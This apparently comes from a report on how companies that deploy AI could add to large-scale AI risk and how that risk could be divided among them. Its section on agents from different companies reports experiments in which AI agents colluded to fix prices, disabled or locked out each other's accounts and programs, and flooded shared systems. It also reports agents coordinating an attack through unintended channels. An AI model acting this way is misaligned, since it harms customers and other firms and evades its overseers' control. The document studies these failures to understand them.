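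The draft's suggested metrics would not fill the gap because they all concern a company's own systems and their direct effects. They include the performance of AI systems, incident reports, audit results and effects on jobs and human rights. Partnership on AI accepts that many effects of AI are not suited to numerical measurement.

### A proposal with three tiers

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks instead of choosing which risks to cover. Their proposal has three tiers, which they illustrate with a bank similar to the one in the earlier examples.

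| Tier | Who reports | Example for a bank that deploys AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | All large companies | AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| Sector | Companies in sectors that are vulnerable to a particular risk | AI-enabled fraud |
| Role | Companies whose role in developing, supplying or deploying AI gives them responsibility for a risk | Multi-agent risks |

Companies would also have to link each precaution to the risk it addresses. They could acknowledge a weakness without publishing details that would help an attacker. Expert surveys would provide the first version of the lists for each sector and role.

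Today an outsider cannot tell whether a bank that never mentions multi-agent risks has considered them and found them unimportant or has never heard of them. The proposal would make every bank address the same topics, so readers could at least compare the answers. Linking precautions to risks might also discourage boilerplate. But the UK evidence suggests that companies can easily mention a risk without saying anything useful about it, so a regulator would need to reject vague answers.

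The three tiers draw on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's three scopes and on the sector guidance in the ISSB's climate standard. Unlike the scopes, which sort quantities of emissions, the tiers only sort topics by the type of company that should discuss them.

Suppose one bank tests an assistant with 200 customers, while another runs 50,000 AI agents on the same developer's model. The second bank pays the developer far more and depends on the model for far more of its work. Under the proposal, both banks would name the same three risks, and neither would have to say how much it spends on the model, how much of its business would stop if the model failed, or how its use of the model might add to the chance of a catastrophe.

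The proposal also has no equivalent of Scope 3's coverage of suppliers. The bank would report on fraud and its own agents, but the example list includes no risks that arise at the developer, such as a race to release models before they are safe. If experts added competitive dynamics to the list for deployers, the bank would have to acknowledge the race but would not have to estimate its own part in it.

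## How could using AI products add to large-scale AI risk?

A company that only buys AI can add to large-scale risk in at least six ways. Its payments help developers build stronger models, and its adoption pushes rivals to adopt AI faster. It may rely on the same model as many other companies, or run AI agents that interact badly with other companies' agents. It may also hand over decisions that people used to make, and give AI systems access to things worth attacking. These six ways vary widely in how good the evidence is and how much control the company has.

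### Money for stronger models

The fee a bank pays an AI developer first covers the cost of running the model for the bank. The rest helps pay the developer's other costs, including the chips and researchers it needs for its next model. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, point out that AI has high up-front costs and low costs for each additional use, so much of the revenue from a new contract may be left over for development.

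The contract may matter more for its effect on investors. Developers pay for much of their training with money from investors, who want a share of future profits. Suppose investors value a developer at twenty times its yearly revenue. A contract worth $1 million a year could then raise the developer's value by as much as $20 million. The developer doesn't receive that $20 million, but it can raise the same capital by selling fewer shares, or raise more by selling the same number.

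Extra capital adds to catastrophic risk only if the developer uses it to build dangerous models before safety methods are ready for them. A developer that is short of chips or electricity may not be able to build a stronger model right away, even with more money, and it may spend some of the money on safety research. Each step in the argument is plausible but rests on economic reasoning, not on measurements of the effects of customers' money.

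Customers could also contribute their data. The leading developers say they do not train models on business customers' data without permission. Dinneen and Vagle think developers have strong incentives to get around that promise, although they have no proof that any developer has done so. They also find that the contracts leave it unclear whether a developer may use customers' data for things like building tests for its models. They worry that developers will learn enough to compete with their own customers, but the same data could also make the models more capable.

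The bank controls how much it spends, which developer it pays and what its contract says about data, but not what the developer does with the money.

### Pressure to hurry

When one bank launches an AI assistant, its rivals may fear losing customers and buy one too. British companies mentioned competition more often than any other AI risk in their 2025 annual reports. Dinneen and Vagle likewise write that a company that avoids frontier models may be "outmatched by better-equipped competitors".

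Companies in a hurry to use the best AI can make developers hurry too. If banks give their contracts to whichever developer has the best model this quarter, a developer that spends three more months on safety tests may lose those contracts. Its competitors face the same pressure, so they all have a reason to test less.

The best evidence that such races are dangerous is expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the companion survey to *Unmitigated?*, asked 272 experts how likely each AI risk was to cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For competitive dynamics, the average answer was 16.6% if companies and governments carry on as they are and 10% or less if they take practical precautions, so the experts seem to think the risk can be reduced. These are personal judgements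 about races between developers or states, and the survey does not separately estimate the risk from customer pressure.

A bank can't stop its rivals from adopting AI. But if it waits for outside testers to examine a new model before buying it, developers have slightly less reason to release models early.

### Many companies, one model

Millions of businesses get their AI from a handful of developers. If one popular model fails, many of the businesses using it are disrupted at the same time. Ordinary software has already caused failures like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

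Suppose ten banks each use a different model to check payments, and each model fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. All ten will practically never fail on the same day. If they all use the same model, they will fail together on one day in a hundred. Each bank's model fails equally often either way, so the bank's own risk register would look the same. But when payments stop at all ten banks, customers can't switch to another bank as they could if only one were affected.

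Errors of judgement are harder to notice than a crash. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski, 2025) quotes an early warning that gave the example of several banks relying on GPT-4 at once for strategic thinking. If the model overlooked a danger, all of the banks might overlook it.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time on the other, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. So as models improve, buying from a second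 developer may protect a bank less than it expects.

The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job. In a second simulation, where employers had to fill their posts, applicants who found work tended to get jobs they preferred when employers shared a model, because favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

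Copies of a single model are more alike still. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of same-model agents matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The average was about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

independent forecasters = agents ÷ (1 + (agents − 1) × correlation)

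Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)). A bank that has ten copies of a model check one another therefore gets little more information than it would from one copy.

Models might also agree because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they judged a question's difficulty by how many models got it wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would look like a set of hard questions. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but similarity appeared as they added other developers' models for comparison. They conclude that the data cannot show which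 explanation is right.

If every bank's model misjudges the same unusual loans, the banks will lose money together, whether the models share a flaw or the loans were hard to judge. For systemic risk, the cause of these shared mistakes matters less than the losses that result. It is more useful to compare the models with the loan officers who used to decide. If the officers would have made different mistakes from one another, AI has made the banks more likely to fail together.

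### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that are hiring. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it happens.

Two banks each hire one analyst from the same three applicants, only one of whom is good. The banks choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each bank's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time. An algorithm does so 70% of the time, but it gives both banks the same ranking. When a ranking is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be second or third. The table shows a bank's chance of hiring the good applicant.

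| | Other bank uses its recruiter | Other bank uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This bank uses its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| This bank uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each bank does better with the algorithm, whatever the other bank does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, instead of the 44% it would have if both used recruiters. A second recruiter would give the second bank a fresh opinion on the remaining applicants. If both banks use the algorithm and the good applicant is still available, the second bank is choosing from a ranking that has already been wrong once. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both banks would adopt and that would leave both worse off.

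The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg) proves that it stays limited in a much more general version with any number of firms. The best possible arrangement is never more than twice as good as the one that self-interested firms settle on. That is reassuring for everyday decisions, but the proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can grow without limit if rankings violate that assumption badly enough, as they might if a shared model has a serious systematic fault. The result also concerns only the average quality of hires, so it does not cover the damage when ten banks stop making payments on the same day.

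A bank can keep a second supplier and staff who can do the work without either one. It can also avoid following the model's output mechanically. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that employers who take into account that their rivals see the same scores can do much better as a group than employers who all interview the top scorers. But a bank usually doesn't know which models its rivals use, so it can't easily tell how much it adds to the shared dependence.

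### Agents from different companies

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a payment system. When a bank's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the result depends on both agents, but neither company controls both. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that produced all three.

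In a test of collusion, three to eight AI agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. If real companies used such agents, customers could pay more even if no manager had decided to fix prices.

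In the conflict experiment, researchers gave three copies of a model the same piece of software to rewrite, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at first, but they soon treated one another's work as deliberate interference and began disabling each other's accounts and programs. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, more capable models were not reliably more restrained, and copies of the most capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

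Miscoordination occurred when agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

These experiments used one developer's models in artificial settings, and Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave in more varied ways. But agents have coordinated in unwanted ways outside controlled experiments too. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes several cases, including one in which OpenAI's agents used unintended channels to coordinate a real attack on another company. The attack happened during a developer's security tests, so it is only indirect evidence about the agents that banks and retailers use.

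A deployer's control depends on where its agents work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three levels of control. A bank that runs every agent in its own claims process can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace with agreed rules, the bank controls only its own agents and relies on the other members to follow the rules. On the open internet, its agents may deal with unknown agents, and there is no central authority. The bank can still decide whether to send its agents there.

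### Decisions that move from people to AI

Companies that use AI could also weaken human control without any accident or attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people may lose influence step by step as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for them in almost every role, including work, decision-making and companionship. Institutions now look after people's interests partly because they need people, and the pressure to do so weakens as that need declines.

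In a bank, the change might begin with a model that recommends which loans to approve while an officer makes the decision. The officer agrees nearly every time, so the bank gives each officer more cases and later employs fewer of them. After some years, nobody at the bank can judge whether the recommendations are good. If most employers did the same, workers would have less bargaining power, and governments might depend less on taxes from wages and more on taxes from companies that run AI. This could happen even if each employer's choice were sensible and each model worked as its designers intended. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' wishes would not solve the problem on its own.

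This is the most speculative of the six ways. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI risk scenarios, argues that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. Progress could stall, or voters could object long before they lost the power to do so. The rapid advances of 2026 make a stall look less likely, but they do not show that people would fail to react.

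The idea of gradual disempowerment is also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes it seriously but says it still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. The loss of control could be so subtle that nobody detects it in time. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for research on how to tell useful assistance from harmful displacement, and on where the tipping points lie. Until researchers answer those questions, a bank can't tell whether automating its loan decisions adds to the risk.

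The bank has a good deal of control over its own contribution. It can keep enough trained people to overrule the model, and it can check now and then that they do. It has much less control over whether its competitors save money by dismissing theirs.

### Access for attackers and faulty models

An assistant that can read only the bank's published loan terms can do little worse than give a wrong answer. If it can also read customers' accounts, send emails and move money, an attacker who tricks it can do those things too, and a faulty model can do them when it shouldn't, even if nobody attacks it. When the bank widens the assistant's permissions, it increases the damage the model can do if it misbehaves, though it doesn't make the model more likely to misbehave.

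In Anthropic's conflict experiment, some agents had administrator rights that let them lock others out. With narrower permissions, they would have had fewer ways to fight.

One careless bank mainly endangers itself and its customers. The risk becomes large when thousands of companies give the same model wide access, because a single weakness could expose all of them. Anderson warns that many copies of a model could go wrong together if they encounter the same trigger in a shared environment, and recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another family. Of the factors on this list, deployers have the most control over access. They can limit permissions, require a person to approve large payments, and make sure they can shut an agent down.

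### Which parts resemble emissions?

Paying developers and adding to competitive pressure mainly increase the chance that someone builds a dangerous system, or builds it too soon. Shared dependence, interacting agents and wide access mainly increase the damage when something fails. Handing decisions to AI also increases the damage, because fewer people can notice and correct mistakes.

| How the bank adds to risk | Main effect | Closest comparison |
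|---|---|---|
| Pays developers | Stronger models arrive sooner | Emissions |
| Adds to competitive pressure | Developers spend less time on safety | Emissions, in part |
| Relies on a common model | Many companies fail at once | Financial crisis |
| Runs agents that deal with others | Failures spread between companies | Financial crisis |
| Hands decisions to AI | People lose the ability to correct mistakes | Slow build-up, like emissions |
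| Gives AI wide access | Each failure does more damage | Unsafe premises; financial crisis if many share a model |

Of the ways that using AI could add to risk, customers' payments are the most like carbon dioxide emissions, because they add up in the developer's budget and a dollar buys as many chips whether it comes from a bank or a retailer. Unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, dollars can differ in the harm they do, because a careless developer may spend them more dangerously than a careful one. Competitive pressure also builds up from many small decisions, but an announcement by one famous bank may influence its rivals more than the decisions of a hundred small firms.

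When many companies depend on the same AI model, each can add to systemic risk much as a bank can add to a financial crisis. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the concept of systemic risk to events such as the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. It argues that AI can produce similar failures when many institutions adopt one model, or several models with the same weaknesses. A bank's contribution then depends on which models other banks use. If it is the only user of a model, it adds nothing to the shared dependence, but if nine other banks already rely on that model, their customers lose one of the few alternatives they would have had if the model failed.

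*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes a related distinction between linear risks, which follow a direct path from cause to harm, and non-linear risks, which involve feedback and cascades. Traditional risk management suits linear risks. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods that study how the parts of a system affect one another. A bank can't do this by examining only its own AI.

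The same choice can also reduce one risk and increase another. If most banks use the model from the most careful developer, a bank that switches to a less popular model makes the financial system more varied, but its money may now go to a developer that takes more risks. A bank that combined these effects into a single total could not see this tradeoff from the total.

### How deployment can lower the risk

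Using AI can also make large-scale failures less likely. In the hiring example, the chance that one of the two banks hires the good applicant is 91% when only one bank uses the algorithm, 88% when each uses its own recruiter, and 85% when both use the algorithm. A new model can therefore make a group of companies more reliable if it adds a different way of making decisions instead of replacing all the existing ones.

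Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Using its Mythos Preview model, the agents found 266. If maintainers fix such flaws in time, everyone who uses the software becomes safer, including companies that have never bought AI. But attackers can search with similar models, and they need to find only one flaw that nobody has fixed.

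Wide use also reveals faults while models are still weak enough for people to contain. Anthropic designed its conflict experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real deployment, and it could then measure whether newer models did better. Other developers can learn from such a discovery only if someone publishes it, and companies almost never describe AI incidents in their filings. The bank can help by recording its agents' failures and reporting them to the developer. It can do this without giving the agents wide access, because an agent that tries to disable a colleague's account reveals the fault even if it lacks the permission to succeed.

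## Can one company's share of AI risk be calculated?

A company can estimate its share of AI risk, but the estimate depends on the rule for dividing the risk and on inputs that nobody can measure. Estimates of the risk a company contributes through the fees it pays to a developer can differ by a factor of thousands, even when all the inputs are defensible. Banks and their supervisors can count some other things quite well, such as how many banks depend on the same model, but these counts don't give the probability of a catastrophe.

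### Three rules for dividing a risk

The simplest rule is attributional. It gives each company the same fraction of the risk as its fraction of total spending on AI:

company's part = total risk × (company's spending ÷ everyone's spending)

The marginal contribution, as in consequential accounting, is:

company's part = total risk − risk without the company

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, imagines the companies joining one at a time. It records how much the risk rises when a given company joins, then averages that rise over every possible order:

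company's part = average over all orders of (risk just after it joins − risk just before)

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if at least three companies adopt an AI system and zero otherwise, perhaps because three customers bring in enough money to build a dangerous model. Five companies adopt it and pay the same fee. If any one of them had stayed out, four would remain and the risk would still be 10%, so each company's marginal contribution is zero. A company's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the risk when it joins, taken over every order in which the five could join. The third to join raises the risk from zero to 10%, and the others add nothing. Each company comes third in a fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2%.

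If only three companies adopt the system, any one of them could have prevented the whole risk by staying out, so each one's marginal contribution is 10%.

| Adopters | Actual risk | Spending share, each | Marginal contribution, each | Sum of marginal contributions | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Three | 10% | 3.3% | 10% | 30% | 3.3% |

The marginal contributions add up to zero in one case and to three times the actual risk in the other. Shapley values always add up to the total risk. In this example they match the spending shares only because the companies pay equal fees. If one of the five pays $6 million and the others pay $1 million each, the spending rule assigns 6% to the large customer and 1% to each small one. The Shapley values stay at 2% each, because every adopter counts equally towards the threshold of three. If the threshold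 were $3 million in fees instead of three companies, the Shapley values would also be 6% and 1%. So dividing risk by spending is reasonable when the risk depends on how much companies pay, but works poorly when it depends on how many companies do the same thing.

A government that wants to split a bill among companies needs parts that add up to the total, so it would choose spending shares or Shapley values. A company deciding whether to adopt the system needs to know its marginal contribution, which is how much its decision would change the risk. But it usually has to decide before it knows what the others will do. If it thinks zero, one, two, three or four other adopters are equally likely, it has a one-in-five chance of being the one that crosses the threshold. Its expected marginal contribution is then 2%, the same as its Shapley value among five companies.

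Calculating Shapley values exactly requires knowing the risk for every possible group of companies. Five companies form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and forty form more than a trillion. A computer can estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which companies could be added, but this still requires the risk for each group sampled, and nobody knows how dangerous AI would be if only a particular group of companies had bought it.

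### How economists measure a bank's part in a crisis

Financial economists faced a similar problem after the crisis of 2007–09, and they had far better data. Their starting point was value at risk, the loss that a firm should exceed only rarely, such as in one week out of a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, apply this idea to the whole financial system and measure how it changes when one bank is in trouble:

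ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − system's value at risk when the bank is in its median state

If the financial system's weekly value at risk is $50 billion when a bank's condition is normal and $80 billion when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, $30 billion. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that ΔCoVaR tends to be higher for banks that are larger, borrow heavily, or fund long-term loans with short-term debt. A forward-looking version of the measure, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of banks' actual contributions in the crisis.

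In data from before the financial crisis, Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between a bank's own riskiness and its contribution to systemic risk. An ordinary risk register records the risks to a company, so it is also a poor guide to how much the company adds to systemic risk.

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, start from a bad day for the system and look at what happens to the bank:

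marginal expected shortfall = the bank's average loss on the market's worst days

The worst days are usually defined as the worst 5%, or 50 out of 1,000 trading days. If the bank's shares fell by an average of 6% on those days, its marginal expected shortfall is 6%. The figures for all firms, weighted by each firm's share of the market, add up to the market's average loss on those days, so the measure divides the whole loss among firms without overlap. Acharya and colleagues combine this measure with the bank's borrowing to estimate how likely the bank is to run short of capital when the whole system is short. They argue that a tax based on this estimate would make banks take account of the harm they cause to others.

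Both measures rely on share prices moving together, which does not prove that one bank harmed another. If a property crash hits two banks at once, each can have a high ΔCoVaR even if its own failure would leave the other unharmed. Similarly, a bank can have a high marginal expected shortfall simply because its shares swing widely with the market.

Extreme losses are also rare by definition. Estimated risk looks low after a run of good years and jumps when a crisis arrives, according to Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's research blog. Rules tied to current estimates would therefore be lax in a boom and strict in a slump. Adrian and Brunnermeier designed the forward-looking version of their measure to avoid this.

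Measuring AI risk this way would be much harder. Anthropic sold shares to the public only in November 2026, OpenAI has not yet done so, and there has been no AI catastrophe whose effect on share prices could be measured. Share prices also reflect only what shareholders stand to lose, a tiny part of the harm in a worldwide disaster.

Bank supervisors also use a method that does not need market prices. They collect facts about each bank, including its size, its links with other firms and how easily a competitor could take over its services. They could collect the same kinds of facts about a bank's use of AI.

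### How scientists link an emitter to a heatwave

Climate scientists can estimate a single large emitter's marginal contribution to a particular heatwave. They add up the emissions from the fuel that an oil company has sold over several decades, then run a climate model twice, once with all historical emissions and once without that company's. They use the difference in temperature to estimate how much hotter or more likely the company's emissions made the heatwave. If the heatwave has a 10% chance each year in the first run and an 8% chance in the second, the company's emissions account for two percentage points of that chance.

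This works because scientists can test climate models against more than a century of weather records. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development that could be run with and without a bank's fees.

### What it costs to offset a subscription

One way around the missing data is to estimate the cost of offsetting the harm instead of the size of the harm. A simple 2025 model estimates, in four steps, how much an AI chatbot subscriber would have to donate to AI safety charities to offset the harm from paying a frontier developer.

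1. A dollar of revenue raises the developer's valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at about 36 times its revenue in 2025, but a typical startup was worth about seven times its revenue. The model's middle figure is seven, so the dollar adds $7.
2. A higher valuation lets the developer raise and spend more money. Startups tend to raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation. At 10%, the developer spends another 70 cents.
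3. The extra spending is a share of everything that frontier developers spend, which the model puts at $66 billion for 2026.
4. Multiplying that share by the cost of cancelling all the harm gives the donation. The model assumes that AI safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. The total therefore lies between $300 million and $10 billion.

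As a formula:

donation = fee × (valuation ÷ revenue) × (money raised ÷ valuation) × (cost of cancelling all harm ÷ industry spending)

If cancelling the harm costs $5 billion, a $1 subscription fee requires a donation of about $0.05. The model uses ranges instead of single values. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the donation and repeats this many times. The median donation is $0.06 per dollar of subscription, but the mean is $0.87.

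The gap arises because the inputs are multiplied together, so a few combinations of high values produce very large donations. These raise the mean but leave the median almost unchanged. For example, if 19 of 20 equally likely cases required 6 cents and the twentieth required $16.26, the median would be 6 cents and the mean 87 cents.

In principle, someone who wants to cover the expected harm should use the mean, because it includes the rare, expensive cases. But this mean depends on extreme values that the model's written explanation does not justify. If half the results are below 6 cents, the other half must average at least $1.68 to bring the overall mean to 87 cents. The highest values justified in the explanation (36 times revenue, 20% and $10 billion) give only $1.09 when combined.

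The answer is also an offset cost rather than a probability, and the formula doesn't include the chance of a catastrophe. If $5 billion were enough to cancel the harm, the donation would be 5 cents whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 50%. The model assumes that a millionth of the money cancels a millionth of the harm, and that enough money would make AI safe. Its creator accepts that this last assumption is false and uses it to keep the calculation simple.

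### The calculation for a company that spends $10 million

A company that pays a developer $10 million a year is a large customer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 only about 250 of Anthropic's customers had spent more than that over the previous twelve months. If the 2025 model's results are left unchanged, such a company would donate $600,000 a year using the median or $8.7 million using the mean.

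Those results are out of date because the industry has grown much faster than the model assumed. OpenAI alone spent $34 billion in 2025 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its expected revenue for 2026 is $35 billion, with an expected cash burn of $45 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). That implies spending of about $80 billion, more than the model's figure for the entire industry.

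Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and expenses of $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion and spent $17.5 billion in that quarter. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter, it will spend about $52 billion in the year.

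Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at a large multiple of their annualised revenue, which is roughly what each company would take in over a year at its current pace. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

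| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $35bn | about $50bn |
| Spending in 2026 | about $80bn | about $52bn |
| Annualised revenue, autumn 2026 | $50bn | $81bn |
| Valuation at latest share sale | $1,250bn | $1,500bn |
| Valuation ÷ annualised revenue | 25 | 19 |
| Money sought or raised in that sale | $20bn | $81bn |
| Same, as a share of valuation | 1.6% | 5.4% |

OpenAI had not finished raising its $20 billion by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic together will spend roughly $130 billion in 2026. One assumption in the 2025 model was that three leading developers accounted for half of the industry's spending. If OpenAI and Anthropic now account for half, the industry total is about $260 billion.

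If the developer is valued at 20 times its revenue, the company's $10 million adds $200 million to that valuation. If the developer raises 5% of that increase, it spends another $10 million, or about 0.004% of the industry's spending. If cancelling all the harm costs $5 billion, the company should donate about $190,000 a year, or 2 cents for every dollar it spends on AI.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

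| Input | Central value | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation ÷ revenue | 20 | 7 gives $67,000 | 36 gives $350,000 |
| Money raised ÷ valuation | 5% | 1.6% gives $62,000 | 20% gives $770,000 |
| Industry spending | $260bn | $520bn gives $96,000 | $130bn gives $380,000 |
| Cost of cancelling all harm | $5bn | $0.3bn gives $12,000 | $10bn gives $380,000 |
| All four together | | $650 | $5.5 million |

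The highest result is more than 8,000 times the lowest, so the company can learn very little from the range. The cost could be about the price of an office chair or more than half of its AI budget.

Better financial data would narrow the first three ranges, although a developer's average valuation per dollar of revenue may not accurately predict the effect of one more dollar. Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion for computing by 2045, roughly eleven times its annualised revenue, so its spending depends heavily on sales it expects in the future. Some people argue that developers would find the money without any particular customer, which would move the result towards zero.

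The cost of cancelling the harm is also unknown, and more financial data would not reveal it. The updated calculation keeps this cost at $5 billion, even though its figure for industry spending is four times the 2025 figure. Each dollar of spending therefore appears to do a quarter of the harm it did before, only because developers are spending more. If the cost had grown in line with the industry, it would be about $20 billion, and the company's donation would be $770,000.

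### Dividing the harm by spending instead

The spending-share rule requires fewer guesses. OpenAI and Anthropic will take in about $85 billion in 2026, so if that is half of frontier AI revenue, customers will pay about $170 billion in total. A company that pays $10 million contributes about 0.006% of that, so its share of a $5 billion bill is about $290,000.

This figure is higher than the $190,000 from the offset model because the rule divides the whole bill among customers and assigns nothing to investors, who paid for much of the developers' spending. Including investors would reduce the company's share, much as the rule for financed emissions gives a lower figure when it counts debt as well as equity.

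Price changes also distort spending shares. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A customer that negotiates a discount gives the developer less money, so its share of the funding should fall, but if it runs as many tasks as before, it still depends on the model just as much.

A company's share of spending can also be turned into a probability by multiplying it by an estimate of the total risk. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave an average 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The company's 0.006% share of that risk is about one chance in 79,000 over five years.

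That figure is less precise than it looks because the 21.5% is an average of personal beliefs, which Saeri and colleagues warn against reading as a real-world frequency. The company also can't add its shares of the survey's other risks to this one, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk.

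Converting the probability into money adds much more uncertainty, because the survey's threshold for a catastrophe was either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths. For a $100 billion loss, the company's share of the expected harm is about $250,000 a year. For a million deaths, with each life valued at $10 million (a round figure close to those US regulators use), its share is $25 million a year, or $2.50 of expected harm for every dollar it spent on AI.

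These shares also don't show what would change if the company stopped buying AI. As in the example with five adopters, a company can have a share of the total even when the risk would be the same without that company.

### Turning the answer into an internal price

Many companies use an internal carbon price. Some charge their departments a fee for each tonne they emit, and others add a hypothetical cost per tonne when they compare investments. A company could apply a similar price to its AI spending, although the methods so far for setting one give very different results.

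| Method | Yearly cost on $10 million | Price per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Offset model, $5bn to cancel all harm | $190,000 | 2 cents |
| Offset model, cost grows with the industry | $770,000 | 8 cents |
| Spending share of a $5bn bill | $290,000 | 3 cents |
| Spending share of expert risk, $100bn loss | $250,000 | 2.5 cents |
| Spending share of expert risk, a million deaths | $25 million | $2.50 |

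Three of the five prices are between 2 and 3 cents, but their agreement is not good evidence that the true price is in that range. Two of them use the same guess of $5 billion, and the third uses a loss of $100 billion only because the survey happened to set its threshold there.

Like a flat levy, a flat price of 3 cents does not favour the safer developer. It could even discourage the company from choosing that developer, because the internal fee would be larger if the safer developer charged more. The price therefore needs to be adjusted for each developer.

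Suppose a careless developer charges $10 million and a careful one charges $10.3 million, and the company judges that a dollar paid to the careful developer does half as much harm. If the company sets an internal price of 2 cents per dollar paid to the careless developer, and half that for the careful one, the careless developer is cheaper, at $10.20 million against $10.40 million including the internal charge. At 8 cents, the careful developer is cheaper, at $10.71 million against $10.80 million. The careful developer becomes the cheaper choice when the internal price rises above about 6 cents.

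The company's managers can therefore ask whether they would price the harm at more than 6 cents per dollar, rather than trying to find the right price. They may still disagree, but their disagreement will be about a specific threshold. The threshold depends heavily on the claim that the careful developer does half as much harm. If it does 90% as much, the price would have to be about 41 cents to justify the extra $300,000. No one has measured the right adjustment for any developer, so the company would have to estimate it by judging each developer's safety testing and conduct.

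An internal price could also raise money for AI safety research, but donating that money would offset only the harm a company does by funding AI developers. If the bank and nine others rely on the same model, all ten will stop making payments when it fails, however much they have given to safety charities.

### Where a number means something

Emissions accounting works because emissions can be measured in a common unit and added together, cause harm in proportion to their amount, come from activities that companies can observe, and can be estimated using average factors. None of the six ways that using AI could add to large-scale risk meets all of these conditions.

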